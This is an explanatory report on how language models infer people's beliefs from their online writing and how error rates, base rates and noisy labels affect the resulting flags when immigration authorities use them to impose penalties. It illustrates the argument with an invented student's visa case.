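# Error rates and base rates when language models infer people's beliefs and the result leads to penalties

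## Inferring a belief from someone's writing, and punishing them for it

Belief inference means estimating, from someone's writing, a view or allegiance they may never have stated, such as a party, a religion or sympathy for an armed group. Large language models, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, can attempt it on anyone who has posted online. *ICE Deploying Tech to Monitor Social Media Constantly* (Wilkins, 2026) reported in December 2026 that US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) plans to watch "all social media activities" in the country in real time. In August a federal judge in California had ruled that the government's effort to deport noncitizens was unconstitutionally silencing critics, according to CBS News' *Trump cannot deport students for criticizing Israel, federal judge rules*.

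### From a forum comment to a visa review

In an invented case, Ines Trabelsi is a Tunisian doctoral student who is studying civil engineering at an American university on a student visa. She posts on a public forum under a username, mostly about concrete, football and her landlord. During a war abroad, she also writes about forty comments on the fighting, in which she calls the bombing a crime and quotes a militant group's slogan to mock it. Eight months later, an official opens a review of her visa. Six steps lead from her comments to a penalty, and a different kind of mistake can occur at each.

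First, a contractor copies Ines's public comments into a database, along with whatever else the forum shows. *Stop the Chill* (2026), a briefing by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, lists likes, follows and tags beside posts as raw material for inferring political values, and contrasts scanning everyone in this way with following one suspect's trail. Most errors at this step are omissions. The copy includes Ines's slogan but may lack the comment she was answering, and without it a reader can't tell she was joking. Single comments also contain very little information. In the Reddit data that Lee, Kim and colleagues collected for *LLMs Can Infer Political Alignment from Online Conversations* (2026), nearly nine in ten comments had five tokens (words or pieces of words) or fewer, so the researchers joined each user's comments within a forum into one longer text.

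Someone then has to tie the username to Ines. The contractor might match an email address or a photograph, or use a model to infer identifying details. Staab, Vero and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Memorization*, showed that models can work out an author's location, age or occupation from ordinary comments. They cite older research that a few attributes, such as location, gender and date of birth, are enough to single out half of the US population. If the contractor matches the username to the wrong person, the penalty could fall on a stranger even if the model interpreted every comment correctly. When a US immigration agency tried software for this matching, it recorded a low "match confidence", as Nextgov's *Watchdog* (2017) reported.

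A language model then receives the comments with an instruction to estimate whether their author sympathises with the militant group. It returns "yes", with a stated confidence of 4 out of 5. This output is a flag, meaning a signal that a person probably holds the belief in question. Flagging someone who does not hold the belief is a false positive, and failing to flag someone who does is a false negative. Ines is a false positive, probably because of the mocked slogan.

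A flag becomes legal grounds for action only when an official fits the estimated belief to a category in law or policy, such as endorsing terrorism. Suppose the model had reported only, and correctly, that Ines bitterly opposes the war. Opposing a war is different from supporting one of the forces fighting it, but many people confuse the two. Axios' *State Dept. to use AI to revoke visas of foreign students*, a March 2025 report on a US programme of AI-assisted account reviews, noted that in some surveys a plurality of voters does not distinguish support for Hamas from support for the Palestinian people. A senior official told the outlet that a post that looks "pro-Hamas" could be grounds for revoking a visa. Officials can also widen the category. Sledge (2026), in *Rubio Is Trying to Keep Leftists Out of U.S*, reported that a new State Department policy on "far-left terrorism" could reach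 activists who promote boycotts. Officials can therefore misclassify a belief that the model inferred correctly, and testing the model's accuracy would not reveal the mistake.

An operator, the official who reads the flag and acts on it, then opens the file. The operator should catch the earlier mistakes at this stage, and could do so by finding the original thread, seeing the joke and closing the case. But the operator may have a confidence score, forty comments without their context and several hundred other files waiting. Under these conditions, the operator may show automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without an independent check. Ines could supply the missing context if she knew that anyone wanted it, but International Business Times UK reported in *ICE Monitors 9 Social Media Platforms in Real Time* (2026) that the people ICE monitors will get no direct notice.

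The last step is the sanction, a loss that an authority imposes on a person because of a flag. The official in Ines's case could ask her to an interview or cancel her visa. The mistake at this step is to impose a sanction that is harsher than the evidence justifies, or one that nobody can reverse when the evidence turns out to be wrong.

### Why no one has to train a model for the job

Until a few years ago, the inference step was the hard one to build. An agency that wanted to detect sympathy for a group first had to gather a large collection of texts by people whose views it already knew, which served as reference labels. Software then turned each text into features, often simple word counts, and fitted a weight to each feature, so that words more common among known sympathisers raised the score. The finished classifier could detect only the sympathy it was trained to detect, and it worked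 best on texts that resembled its training set.

The main constraint was a lack of labelled data. Staab and colleagues found only one commonly used source of labelled English data for author profiling (the older name for inferring traits from text), a yearly competition whose labels usually covered little beyond gender and age. For their own study, they labelled 520 Reddit profiles by hand, which took about 112 hours.

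A large language model gets round this because of its training, which adjusts its internal weights to predict the next word in an enormous body of text, much of it from the web. Predicting well depends on learning which words, places, tastes and opinions go together, and the model uses those associations when it responds to a prompt. In one example from Staab and colleagues, a commenter complains about getting stuck at an intersection waiting for a "hook turn". GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, correctly placed the writer in Melbourne, where drivers are known for that manoeuvre, although nobody had trained it for that task.

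The operator writes a template that puts a fixed instruction before the person's text and a fixed ending after it, which can specify the form of the answer. The operator can look for a different belief by rewriting one sentence. Staab and colleagues estimated that using a model costs a hundredth as much as using human labellers and takes less than a two-hundredth of the time. However, none of the eight attributes they tested was a belief. They were matters of fact, such as age, income and place of birth.

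Lee and colleagues used the same kind of procedure to infer political party. They took 3,511 Debate.org users who had declared themselves Republican or Democrat, and 1,992 Reddit users whom they labelled by the partisan forum where the user's comments won approval. They gave these users' texts to GPT-4o, a 2024 model from OpenAI, and Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta that anyone can download. The prompt asked for a party and a confidence from 1 to 5. The models' confidence was higher on texts containing openly political words such as "abortion" and "tax", and also on texts that mentioned Tesla or Taylor Swift.

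The improvement over older methods was modest on single texts. Lee and colleagues scored the models with F1, which rewards finding the members of each group without mislabelling others, and on which random guessing would earn 0.5 in this test. GPT-4o scored 0.647 on Debate.org, against 0.612 for the best conventional classifier, and 0.624 on Reddit, against 0.579. The small Llama model did slightly better than the conventional classifiers on Debate.org and worse on Reddit. The gap grew when the researchers pooled many texts by the same author, and newer models may well do better. The larger change is in the labour required, because a result that used to take a labelled collection and someone who knew how to fit a classifier now takes a paragraph of instructions.

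This has two consequences for someone like Ines. The prompt in this study allowed only two answers, Republican or Democratic. That is reasonable in a test where everyone belongs to one camp, but an agency that copied the design would classify everyone it screened as one or the other, including people who are neither. The second consequence seems more serious. In the older method, developers trained a classifier on labeled examples and could hold some back to count how often it got them wrong. An agency with a prompt can start flagging people immediately, without making that count.

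### Counting right and wrong flags

Suppose an agency finds 200 people whose views it knows, 100 who sympathise with a particular group and 100 who do not, and runs all their posts through a language model. These numbers are invented.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold the belief | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Do not hold it | 20 | 80 | 100 |
| Total | 100 | 100 | 200 |

Four measures come out of this table.

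- Sensitivity is the share of people who hold the belief that the model flags. Here it is 80 of 100, or 80%.
- The false-positive rate is the share of people who do not hold the belief that the model flags anyway: 20 of 100, or 20%.
- Precision, which medical writers call positive predictive value, is the share of flagged people who really hold the belief. The model flagged 100 people and 80 of them hold it, so precision is 80%.
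- The base rate is the share of the whole screened group that holds the belief: 100 of 200, or 50%.

Sensitivity and precision are both 80% only because the numbers are so even. Sensitivity is the share of people holding the belief whom the model flagged, read along the top row. Precision is the share of flagged people who hold the belief, read down the first column. An agency buying a model will probably ask about sensitivity, since it wants to know how many sympathisers it would catch. Ines has already been flagged, so she needs to know the precision, or how often a flag is right.

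The likelihood ratio is sensitivity divided by the false-positive rate, and it gives the factor by which a flag should multiply the odds that a person holds the belief. In the table it is 80% over 20%, or 4. Before the model ran, the odds that a person picked at random from the 200 held the belief were 1 to 1. After a flag they are 4 to 1, or an 80% probability. This result depends heavily on the starting odds, and few agencies screen a population in which half the people hold the belief they are looking for.

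An agency can also trade one error for the other. If it counts only answers with a confidence of 5 as flags, the model might flag 60 of the 100 sympathisers and 5 of the rest. Precision rises to 92% (60 of 65 flags), but sensitivity drops to 60%, so 40 sympathisers are missed. Which setting is better depends on what happens to the people who are flagged and those who are not, so it can't be determined from the model's output.

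These figures all describe the inference step alone. If the agency ties 95% of accounts to the right person, and 90% of the beliefs it correctly detects fall within the official category, the chance that all three steps went right for a given flag is 0.80 × 0.95 × 0.90, or about 68%. The 95% and 90% are guesses for illustration, and the calculation assumes that errors at one step don't make errors at another more likely. Still, a vendor could truthfully advertise 80% precision to an agency when only about two-thirds of its case files are correct.

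### What the flagged person stands to lose

Sanctions differ in how much they take from a person and in whether the loss can be reversed. Canada's government uses similar criteria for automated decisions in general. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, a questionnaire mandatory under the federal directive on automated decisions, sorts systems into four levels from little impact to very high, partly by how long the effects last and how reversible they are. An earlier version described the mildest decisions as "reversible and brief" and the gravest as "irreversible and perpetual".

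The two criteria are more useful here than the score. Questions about the impact of the decision supply at most 52 of the 169 risk points, and the rest come from matters such as data and project design, so the total rates a whole project and is a weak guide to one penalty. The instructions also direct a department that does not know an answer to choose the lowest-scoring option, which is an odd rule for systems whose error rates may not have been measured.

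The lightest sanction is closer scrutiny, such as an extra interview, slower processing of an application, or a human review of the account. An agency can end it at any time, but the person may never learn of it, in which case nobody complains and the flag stays on file.

Account closure does more harm, especially to someone who uses the account to earn a living or keep in touch with family. A platform can usually restore the account, but it can't make up for the weeks the person spent without it. Job loss is harder to repair. An employer may reinstate the worker, but by then the worker may have missed rent and colleagues may be spreading rumors.

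An official could restore Ines's visa with a signature, but if she has already left the country, that would not undo the loss of a term of laboratory work and perhaps her place on the project. The State Department said in August 2026 that it had revoked more than 175,000 visas since January 2025. Greene (2026), in *The Trump Administration Has Revoked More Than 175,000 Visas*, reported that the department attributed the majority to "criminal activity", so the total doesn't measure how many people lost a visa over a belief.

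Detention is the most severe of the five penalties and the least reversible. A court can order a release and perhaps compensation, but it cannot restore the lost time. Detention also tends to follow other penalties. If an official revokes a student's visa, the student may lose the job that depended on it and then face detention for being in the country without permission. The official may have thought of revoking the visa as a modest measure.

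## What the model is looking for and how its answers are checked

In Ines's case, the model was asked whether she sympathises with a militant group. "Sympathises" can cover at least five different claims. Each needs its own evidence, and a bare "yes" doesn't show which one it supports.

### Five claims about one person

The narrowest claim is that a particular text expresses a stance, a position for or against something. A reader who knows the language and the setting can check this claim against the text and the conversation around it. Most readers who saw the full threads could probably agree on what Ines meant in each of her forty comments.

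A person may hold a settled belief without ever putting it in writing. Bhattacharya, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing user stance detection on social media using language models*, treat a stance as a public evaluation and an attitude as a private one, and expect the two to match only imperfectly. To establish a belief, an agency would need consistent statements from different times and settings, and ideally the person's answer to a direct question.

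Researchers can measure the gap between the views people seem to express in posts and the views they report by studying people who have both posted and answered a survey. Joseph, Shugars and colleagues (2021), in *(Mis)alignment Between Stance Expressed in Social Media Data and Public Opinion Surveys*, studied 1,129 Twitter users who had taken a US survey. Five of the researchers labelled the users' tweets as for, against or neutral on Donald Trump, masks, lockdowns and covid vaccines. Leaving aside neutral answers, about 30% of the users whose tweets looked pro-vaccine or pro-mask had given the opposite answer in the survey, as had about 25% of those whose tweets looked anti-Trump. By contrast, tweets that looked pro-Trump or anti-vaccine matched the survey more than 90% of the time. The labellers knew the subject, and a model that classified the tweets exactly as they did would have the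 same gap.

This may be partly because people adjust what they post. In the survey behind *Silence and Noise* (2026), participants on average reported that their public opinions on social media differed from their private beliefs and that they were inclined to conform. About 29% said they amplify their views on social media.

Membership or allegiance is a tie to an organisation, and most of the evidence for it is outside a person's writing, in joining records, payments, or tasks done on the group's instructions. A person can share all of a group's aims without belonging to it, or belong because a brother does.

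Statistical resemblance is the claim that a person looks like the people who hold the belief. Malone, Aiyappa and colleagues (2025), in *What Helps Language Models Predict Human Beliefs*, gave nine fairly small models a short profile of each person, with details such as age, income and self-described religion, and asked whether that person would agree with a given proposition. With only the profile, the best model scored 60 out of 100, compared with about 50 for guessing. Profiles helped most on subjects tied to identity, such as politics and religion. A prediction made this way about Ines would be a guess about what people with her profile tend to think, and she need not have expressed an opinion.

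Larger systems make the same kind of inference from a single opinion. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (Timoneda, 2026) tested six AI systems with scripted users who revealed a view on one topic, such as abortion, and the systems then estimated the users' overall ideology. The estimates were right, but the scripted users had no politics beyond the view the experiment had assigned them, whereas a real opponent of abortion may vote for the left.

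The most serious claim is that someone intends to act, and it needs evidence such as a plan, a target or a purchase. Researchers have nevertheless labelled intention from words alone. For *Predicting the descent into extremism and terrorism* (2025), three raters from one team sorted 839 anonymised quotes into "centrist", "extremist" and "terrorist". They defined "terrorist" to include a willingness to kill or harm civilians, and put 28 quotes in that category. Because the raters judged only the quotes, their labels don't establish whether the speakers were willing to kill.

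Some labelling schemes put several of these claims on one scale. Riabi, Mouilleron and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Dataset Creation*, describe a collection of English, French and Arabic posts labelled with six radicalisation levels. "Expression of Radical Views" is near the bottom, "Associated with Radical Groups" is higher, and a call for action against others is at the top. The collection also labels calls to action separately, which is safer. A platform could use the single scale to decide which posts to check first without much harm. But an immigration official who saw "level 4 of 6" might reasonably conclude that the author belongs to a radical group, when the only evidence was a post.

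### Hard cases

Ines was quoting the slogan she mocked, and models have had trouble telling quoted words from words an author means. Gligorić, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech*, tested OpenAI's models on replies that repeat a hateful or false statement in order to reject it. GPT-4 treated the repeated words as the author's own in 20% of the replies to hate speech and 23% of the replies to misinformation. When asked whether a reply was itself hateful or false, GPT-4 wrongly said yes for about 16% of the replies where it had made this mistake, and for under 5% of the others. Explaining the distinction in the prompt reduced the errors.

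GPT-4 is several generations old, and current models probably do better. They still need to see the whole exchange, because people writing informally often leave out quotation marks. Platform filters can do far worse. *Silencing Empowerment, Allowing Bigotry* (2025) found that Twitch's filter blocked up to 89.5% of harmless examples that used sensitive words to teach or to empower.

Scholars and journalists who cover extremism regularly quote extremists. *Beyond the pale* (Nikolaev and Mattheis, 2026) searched 200,000 documents from a public collection of training text for extremist speech. One model flagged documents, a second model confirmed them, and Mattheis, an expert on extremist speech, read 30 of the confirmed ones. Ten were extremist and six more were hate speech. Four were news reports about extremist or terrorist events, and one was an argument against extremism. Even the correct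 flags could mislead an agency that screens people. One of the texts that Mattheis classed as extremist or hateful came from an investigative archive of leaked chats, and whoever put it there did not deserve that label. According to IANS's *US expands social media checks for visas* (2026), the United States now requires foreign journalists who apply for visas to make their profiles public for screening, and the profile of a reporter who covers armed groups will contain many quotations from them.

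A model can misread an ironic tweet even after flagging possible sarcasm. *Zero-shot Tweet-Level Stance Detection Enhanced by External Knowledge and Reflective Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) describes a tweet that lavishly praised Trump's business talent. The model worked in stages and first raised the possibility that the praise was a sarcastic comment on his political ability, but in its last stage it classified the tweet's author as a Trump supporter. The author backed neither Trump nor Harris. The researchers chose this one example because the model got it wrong, so it can't be used to estimate an error rate.

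People in a debate may argue for positions they don't hold. On Debate.org, one of the two sites that Lee and colleagues used, each debate had one person arguing for a proposition and another against. The researchers gave the models everything a debater wrote in a debate as one text. A model could identify the debater's side perfectly while its answers revealed little about the debater's beliefs. Malone and colleagues instead used the site's votes, in which users marked the side they agreed with, and these are better evidence of belief than debate arguments.

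A like or a repost contains even less information. One Twitter user in the study by Joseph and colleagues reposted a line about staying at home with children being more stressful than going to work. It expressed fatigue with lockdowns, but many parents who posted such things supported lockdowns as health policy. Just Security's *How DHS's New Social Media Vetting Policies Threaten Free Speech* points out that US immigration law could still count a repost as "promoting" its content, because the statute doesn't define the word.

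Old posts can make it unclear which date a claim about someone's beliefs refers to. Many of the vaccine mismatches that Joseph and colleagues found seem to come from people who resisted vaccines early in the pandemic and later got one. An official with only the earlier record would be wrong about their present view, and a model given undated comments can't determine which came last. Changes of mind explain only part of the gap, because at every time interval the researchers examined, two surveys of the same person agreed more often than a tweet and a survey did.

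Idioms are hardest to judge when readers don't recognise them as idioms. Arabic speakers use *shahid*, which dictionaries translate as "martyr", for many people who die violently, including civilians killed by a bomb. If Ines wrote it about a neighbour, a model working from an English translation might take it as praise for a fighter. Riabi and colleagues say labellers need native-like knowledge of a language and its cultural references. They hired linguists who were native French speakers with fluent English, and these annotators' agreement on radicalisation level was 0.50 for French posts and 0.26 for English ones, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The English posts were also cruder and more violent, so language may not fully explain the gap. Among the 30 texts that Mattheis read, four political discussions from outside the Anglo-European world were impossible to classify without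 more context.

The same thing happens within one language. *Policy Over Purpose* (Chance and Chang, 2026) tested eight AI systems on 300 posts containing slurs that the targeted communities have partly reclaimed. None reliably agreed with members of those communities about which uses were hostile. Adding definitions to the prompt changed the models' explanations more than their decisions, so an agency should not expect a better-worded prompt to solve the problem.

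### What reference labels are made of

A tester counts a model's errors against reference labels, which usually come from one of three places.

Self-reported party is the label closest to the belief itself. Lee and colleagues took it from Debate.org profiles. A profile shows what a person was willing to declare in public, and it may be out of date, since the site's debates ran from 2007 to 2018. Self-reports also leave out everyone who preferred not to answer. Few people would admit on a form to the beliefs that agencies most want to find, such as support for a banned group.

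The Reddit labels are based on activity in a partisan forum, which is weaker evidence. Lee and colleagues required only that a commenter's average score from other users was not negative, so the label means that a partisan community tolerated or liked someone's comments. This test could include polite outsiders and exclude loyal members who are abrasive.

The third source is annotators, people who read texts and record a judgment. They tend to agree on explicit statements and disagree on the rest. Joseph and colleagues found almost complete agreement on tweets where both annotators were very confident. Neither annotator was very confident on 61% of the lockdown tweets, and the agreement score for those tweets was 0.40, which the researchers considered well below a reliable level.

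Some labels are even cruder. *Political Leaning and Politicalness Classification of Texts* (2025) reports that in many of the news collections it used, each article inherits the political rating of the outlet that published it, so a conservative columnist's article in a liberal newspaper is labeled liberal. Past penalties are no better as a source of labels, because a revoked visa shows that an official acted, not what the visa holder believed.

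A model can also learn one labeller's habits. When Riabi and colleagues trained a model on the labels of the contractor who built their collection, it scored 65.7 out of 100 against that contractor's labels and 52.6 against a majority vote of annotators.

### What 8% label error hides

Lee and colleagues checked their forum labels by asking five people to guess users' politics from sampled comments. The majority vote matched the forum label 92% of the time. The 8% disagreement is only a rough guide to how many labels are wrong, because it must include some of the annotators' own mistakes and it misses users for whom the label and the majority vote were both wrong. Suppose, for illustration, that exactly 8% of labels are wrong, at random, in a test with equal numbers of people who do and don't hold the belief.

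If about 80 of 1,000 people labeled as not holding a belief actually hold it, a perfect model will flag those 80, and the test will count them as false positives. The model's measured false-positive rate will be 8% and its accuracy on this group 92%, even though it made no mistakes.

A very good model might wrongly flag 0.1% of the people who don't hold the belief. That adds about one flag among the other 920 people and raises the count from 80 to 81. The number of wrong labels in a group this size would vary by about nine in either direction by chance alone, so nobody could detect the extra flag.

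A larger test removes the chance variation but leaves a second problem. The measured rate is a mixture:

measured false-positive rate = 0.92 × true false-positive rate + 0.08 × sensitivity

Very different models can therefore get the same result.

| True false-positive rate | Sensitivity | Measured false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 8.0% |
| 0.1% | 100% | 8.1% |
| 1% | 90% | 8.1% |

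The model in the last row wrongly flags ten times as many people as the one above it. It looks equally good because it also misses a tenth of the people who hold the belief, including some whom the labels wrongly list as not holding it. To tell the two models apart, a tester would have to know the share of wrong labels to within a small fraction of a percentage point, as well as the sensitivity, and imperfect labels can't provide either. An agency that wants to claim a false-positive rate of 0.1% needs labels with an error rate below that, which probably means interviewing people.

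Real label errors are unlikely to be random. In a partisan forum, they probably cluster among moderates and people who enjoy arguing with the other side. A model that scored above 92% in this example would be matching some of the wrong labels, but its developer would report the higher score as an improvement.

### People who belong to neither camp

Polling gives an idea of how many Americans a two-party prompt like the one Lee and colleagues used would misdescribe. Gallup's *New High of 45% in U.S. Identify as Political Independents* (2026) reports that in more than 13,000 interviews during 2025, 27% of US adults called themselves Democrats, 27% Republicans and 45% independents. When interviewers pressed the independents, those who leaned Democratic made up 20% of all adults, those who leaned Republican 15%, and those who leaned neither way 10%.

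If an agency ran the prompt on 1,000 adults chosen at random, the model would assign a party to about 450 people who claim none. The answer is at least arguable for the 350 who lean toward one party, but both available answers are wrong for the other 100. The published accuracy doesn't apply to those 100 because the test included nobody like them. Ines, who can't vote in the United States, would also be assigned a party.

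Adding a third option helps less than one might expect. Joseph and colleagues let their annotators choose "neutral", but the annotators almost never identified the people who had given neutral answers in the survey, although these made up 44% of respondents on vaccines and 37% on lockdowns. Many of those people apparently tweeted only after making up their minds. The annotators also used "neutral" mostly for tweets that gave no sign of a view, though a person who wrote such a tweet may still have had one. A usable prompt needs to offer both "neither", for a person who takes neither side, and "can't tell", for text that doesn't show the person's view. This applies to questions about sympathy for a militant group as well as questions about party, since someone can hate both sides in a war.

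### Categories that nobody has defined

Models can apply the same written definition very differently. Nikolaev and Mattheis gave four models the British government's paragraph-long definition of extremism and the same 200,000 documents, and the number of documents flagged ranged from 195 to 587. The wording of the definition also mattered. When Mattheis read ten confirmed texts for each of three definitions, five were extremist under the British one, three under a definition by the terrorism researcher Alex Schmid, and two under one by the extremism researcher J.M. Berger. Scholars have long argued over the term "extremism", and *IYKYK* (2025), a study of extremist slang, notes that its ambiguity makes labelling difficult and can bias the resulting collections.

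US immigration policy uses vaguer terms than these. USCIS (2025), the agency that decides on green cards and similar benefits, announced that it would check applicants' social media for "anti-American activity" and treat it as an "overwhelmingly negative factor" in discretionary decisions. Asian Journal's *USCIS adds anti-Americanism to immigration screening in discretionary cases* reported that the agency's manual doesn't precisely define anti-Americanism. Supporters told the outlet that the policy strengthens security by keeping benefits from people hostile to US values, but hostility is no easier to test for than anti-Americanism. An earlier notice on antisemitism covers "endorsing, espousing, promoting, or supporting" certain groups and activities. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, calls this wording "nebulous, undefined terminology".

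According to Just Security, government lawyers advised ICE that courts might block it from penalising people for merely "abstract" support of terrorism. That limit would fall somewhere between expressing a stance and having a tie to a group, but a prompt that asks about "support" doesn't separate the cases on either side of it.

A person's party is a fact that a tester can get wrong, but there may be no fact about whether a post is "anti-American." Suppose two experienced officials sort 100 posts and disagree on 20. A model can match only one of them on each of those 20, so its average agreement with the two can't exceed 90%. If the agency instead used one official's answers as the reference labels, a vendor might truthfully report 100% accuracy, but the figure would only measure agreement with that official.

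## How accurately language models read beliefs and traits from writing

Political party is the easiest belief to test, because many people state theirs and a tester can compare it with a model's answer. Researchers usually publish the result as a macro F1 score, which doesn't directly show how many people the model misjudged.

F1 combines precision and sensitivity for one group, such as Republicans, into a single number:

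F1 = 2 × precision × sensitivity ÷ (precision + sensitivity)

Suppose a test contains equal numbers of Republicans and Democrats, and a model labels everyone a Republican. The model's sensitivity for Republicans is 100% and its precision is 50%, so its F1 for them is 0.67. It finds no Democrats, so its F1 for them is 0. Macro F1 is the unweighted average of the two, 0.33. Guessing by coin toss would give a macro F1 of about 0.5.

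If the groups are equal in size and the model errs equally often on both, macro F1 is the same as the share of people it gets right, so 0.65 means about 65 in 100. If the errors fall mostly on one group, the score hides that. These three invented models have the same macro F1:

| Republicans identified correctly | Democrats identified correctly | Democrats wrongly called Republican | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
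| 50% | 90% | 10% | 0.69 |
| 69% | 69% | 31% | 0.69 |
| 90% | 50% | 50% | 0.69 |

An agency looking for Republicans would wrongly flag five times as many Democrats with the lowest-ranked model as with the highest-ranked one. Macro F1 alone is not enough to calculate a false-positive rate.

### Party, from one text or from many

Lee and colleagues split their users almost evenly between the two parties, so their macro F1 scores are roughly the share of right answers. GPT-4o scored 0.647 on single Debate.org texts and 0.624 on single Reddit texts, so it was wrong more than a third of the time. Part of that modest success came from arguments about politics. On Debate.org arguments about other topics, GPT-4o scored 0.619 and a classifier based on weighted word counts scored 0.612, a difference that was not statistically significant.

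An agency would usually have more than one text by a person, and the model does much better with more. The researchers combined the model's answers for all of a user's texts by a majority vote, by an average weighted by stated confidence, or by a vote among only its most confident answers. The last method worked best in 10 of the 12 combinations of model, site and type of text. On non-political Debate.org texts, this method used only 30% of what each user had written.

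| What GPT-4o read | Debate.org | Reddit |
|---|---|---|
| One non-political text | 0.619 | 0.606 |
| All of a user's non-political texts | 0.685 | 0.799 |
| All of a user's political texts | 0.750 | 0.829 |

The gain was larger on Reddit, probably because the average user there had about 23 texts, compared with six on Debate.org. If the model has a 60.6% chance of being right on each text, and its errors on different texts are unrelated, a majority vote over 23 texts will be right about 85% of the time. GPT-4o reached about 80%, even with the confidence scores. Some of the shortfall must come from users who wrote less than average. But the errors are probably related too, since a writing style that misleads the model in a gardening forum will tend to mislead it in a film forum, and collecting more of that person's comments won't correct the mistake.

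The models scored higher on texts where they stated more confidence. GPT-4o scored around 0.5, no better than guessing, on the texts where it was least confident, and above 0.8 where it was most confident. The same pattern held for both models and both sites. A score a little above 0.8 could still mean that nearly one in five of the most confident answers is wrong. On Reddit, where people write casually, most texts got low confidence, so an agency that acted only on the most confident answers would have nothing usable on many people.

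Scores depended heavily on the subject of the writing. On Debate.org, GPT-4o could infer party from a user's arguments about religion (0.742) almost as well as from arguments about politics (0.750). Science (0.698) and health (0.687) were also informative, while sport, music, fashion and films were much less so. Mostly the same subjects were hard for both models, and subjects that were hard on one site tended to be hard on the other. Lee and colleagues found higher scores for subjects whose language resembles political language and for subjects that attract the same users as politics. Some of the most informative words, such as "abortion" and "minimum wage", were about equally common in both parties, so the model must have been using the context as well as the words.

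Ines writes mostly about concrete, football and her landlord, so most of her comments should contain little evidence of her politics, but the prompt still requires an answer for each one.

The researchers list several limits. Their Debate.org users had chosen to publish a party and their Reddit users were active in partisan forums, so both groups were more willing than most people to signal their politics. The study covered only English text and American politics. Developers don't disclose what they train models on, so the researchers couldn't tell whether a model had inferred a user's politics from the text or already learned them in training. Earlier exposure is a real possibility for Debate.org, because anyone could download the debates and the users' declared parties by March 2023, well before OpenAI released the version of GPT-4o in the test.

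Lee and colleagues also warn that other models could give different results, and the two they used are now more than two years old. A current model would probably score higher on the same users, but any model would probably score lower on people who conceal their party or don't have one.

### Facts about a person

Tests on personal facts came earlier and produced higher scores. In 2023, Staab and colleagues found that GPT-4's first guess was right for 85.5% of attributes, and one of its first three guesses was right for 95.2%. First-guess accuracy ranged from 98% for sex to 63% for income, with location at 86%. Larger models did better. The smallest version of Meta's Llama 2 was right 51% of the time, and the largest 66%. After a commercial anonymising tool had deleted every place name it detected, GPT-4 still got 55% of locations right.

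These figures apply only to facts that a human reader could find. The researchers took comments from 381 forums that were likely to contain personal details, labelled an attribute where they could work it out, and scored the models only on the 1,066 labels they were at least "quite certain" about. The 520 people had eight attributes each, 4,160 in total, so the test covered about a quarter. For the rest, the comments apparently gave a human too little information, and the researchers did not measure how often a model would have guessed wrong. An agency that wants an answer about everyone it screens would mostly be asking about untested cases like these.

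Staab and colleagues did not release their profiles, because they described real people. *A Synthetic Dataset for Personal Attribute Inference* introduced a substitute called SynthPAI, in which language models played invented Reddit users and wrote more than 7,800 comments. Human readers could barely tell these from real comments, and tests of 18 models on them supported the same conclusions as real data. SynthPAI has cleaner labels because the researchers assigned each character's age and income in advance. However, language models both wrote the comments and inferred traits from them, and real people may reveal themselves in ways that model-written comments don't capture.

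Later work has mostly refined the method. *GraphProfiler* (Khan, He and colleagues, 2026) compared three ways of profiling people with GPT-4o, and all three were right on 87% to 89% of the SynthPAI attributes. It also tested profiling on real Reddit histories, where only age and sex had reliable labels. Staab and colleagues' direct method scored 92.1% there, but it failed on 7 of 208 users because their histories were too long for the model. The paper's new system handled all 208 users and scored 84.6%.

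The new system also had to cite the posts behind each inference, typically about 3% of what the person had written. Two annotators judged whether sets of posts supported an inference, without knowing which sets the system had cited and which were random posts by the same person. They rated the cited posts as supportive 85% of the time and the random posts as supportive 33% of the time. An official who reads a plausible conclusion alongside a few of someone's posts may well see a connection that isn't there.

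None of these datasets labels people's beliefs. *SPARC* (2026) describes a larger collection, RedDust, that labels more than 300,000 Reddit users by profession, hobby, family status, age and gender, but not by belief.

*Social-HUMINT* (Casoria and Romano, October 2026) tested traits that are more a matter of judgement. Fourteen cybersecurity professionals let a system built on OpenAI models read their public LinkedIn and Facebook pages. The system inferred things such as their main skills, personal interests, tone and career direction, and suggested topics that would get them talking, at a cost of about 16 cents a person. The participants rated the inferences 4.73 out of 5 on average, and 79% of the ratings were the maximum.

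That score of 4.73 out of 5 is probably too generous. The participants saw each inference before judging it, and people readily accept vague or flattering descriptions of themselves, a tendency psychologists call the Barnum effect. The system did less well in a stricter part of the same study, where it had to predict how each participant would rank four options in a series of questions, such as which approach from a stranger would appeal most. It picked the person's first choice about 52% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Its predictions were weakest on personal interests. The study did not cover political or religious beliefs, and 14 people from one professional network are too few to show how often the system would be wrong about the public.

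### When the person has already stated the view

Timoneda's September 2026 audit covered the newest models in any of these studies, including Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and xAI's Grok 4.3. All three companies' systems appeared to judge users' politics well. After revealing a view on one topic, each scripted user asked the system to place them on a scale from 0 (conservative) to 10 (liberal). In the abortion conversations, Grok placed strongly conservative users at 0.06 on average and strongly liberal ones at 9.78. Claude's averages were closer to the middle, at 3.83 and 7.93.

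This task is much easier than inferring beliefs, because the scripts had users state their views outright. In the vaccine script, for example, the user says that vaccines are safe and promises to vote only for candidates who support them. The assistant had to understand a plain statement and know which side of American politics usually makes it. The scripts contained no jokes or unrelated comments, and the users weren't trying to keep anything private.

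The averages also leave out every conversation in which a system declined to give a number. GPT-5.5 gave a number in 73 of 250 conversations about abortion and in only 4 of 250 about climate change. Even on stated views, the placements were less orderly when the topic was less closely tied to the scale. On climate change, Claude put the strongest sceptics at 4.20 and milder sceptics at 3.44, the reverse of the expected order.

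The audit's closest test of extremism compared a user sympathetic to the Nazi period with a neutral user. Grok placed the sympathiser at 0.04 and the neutral user at 4.88. Mistral Small 3.2, an open model from the French company Mistral, gave a number in only 16 of 100 conversations and placed the two users close together, at 6.14 and 5.89. GPT-5.5 and Google's Gemma 4 never gave a number. These refusals wouldn't protect Ines much, since an agency can choose a model that answers.

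### Predicting one person's answers

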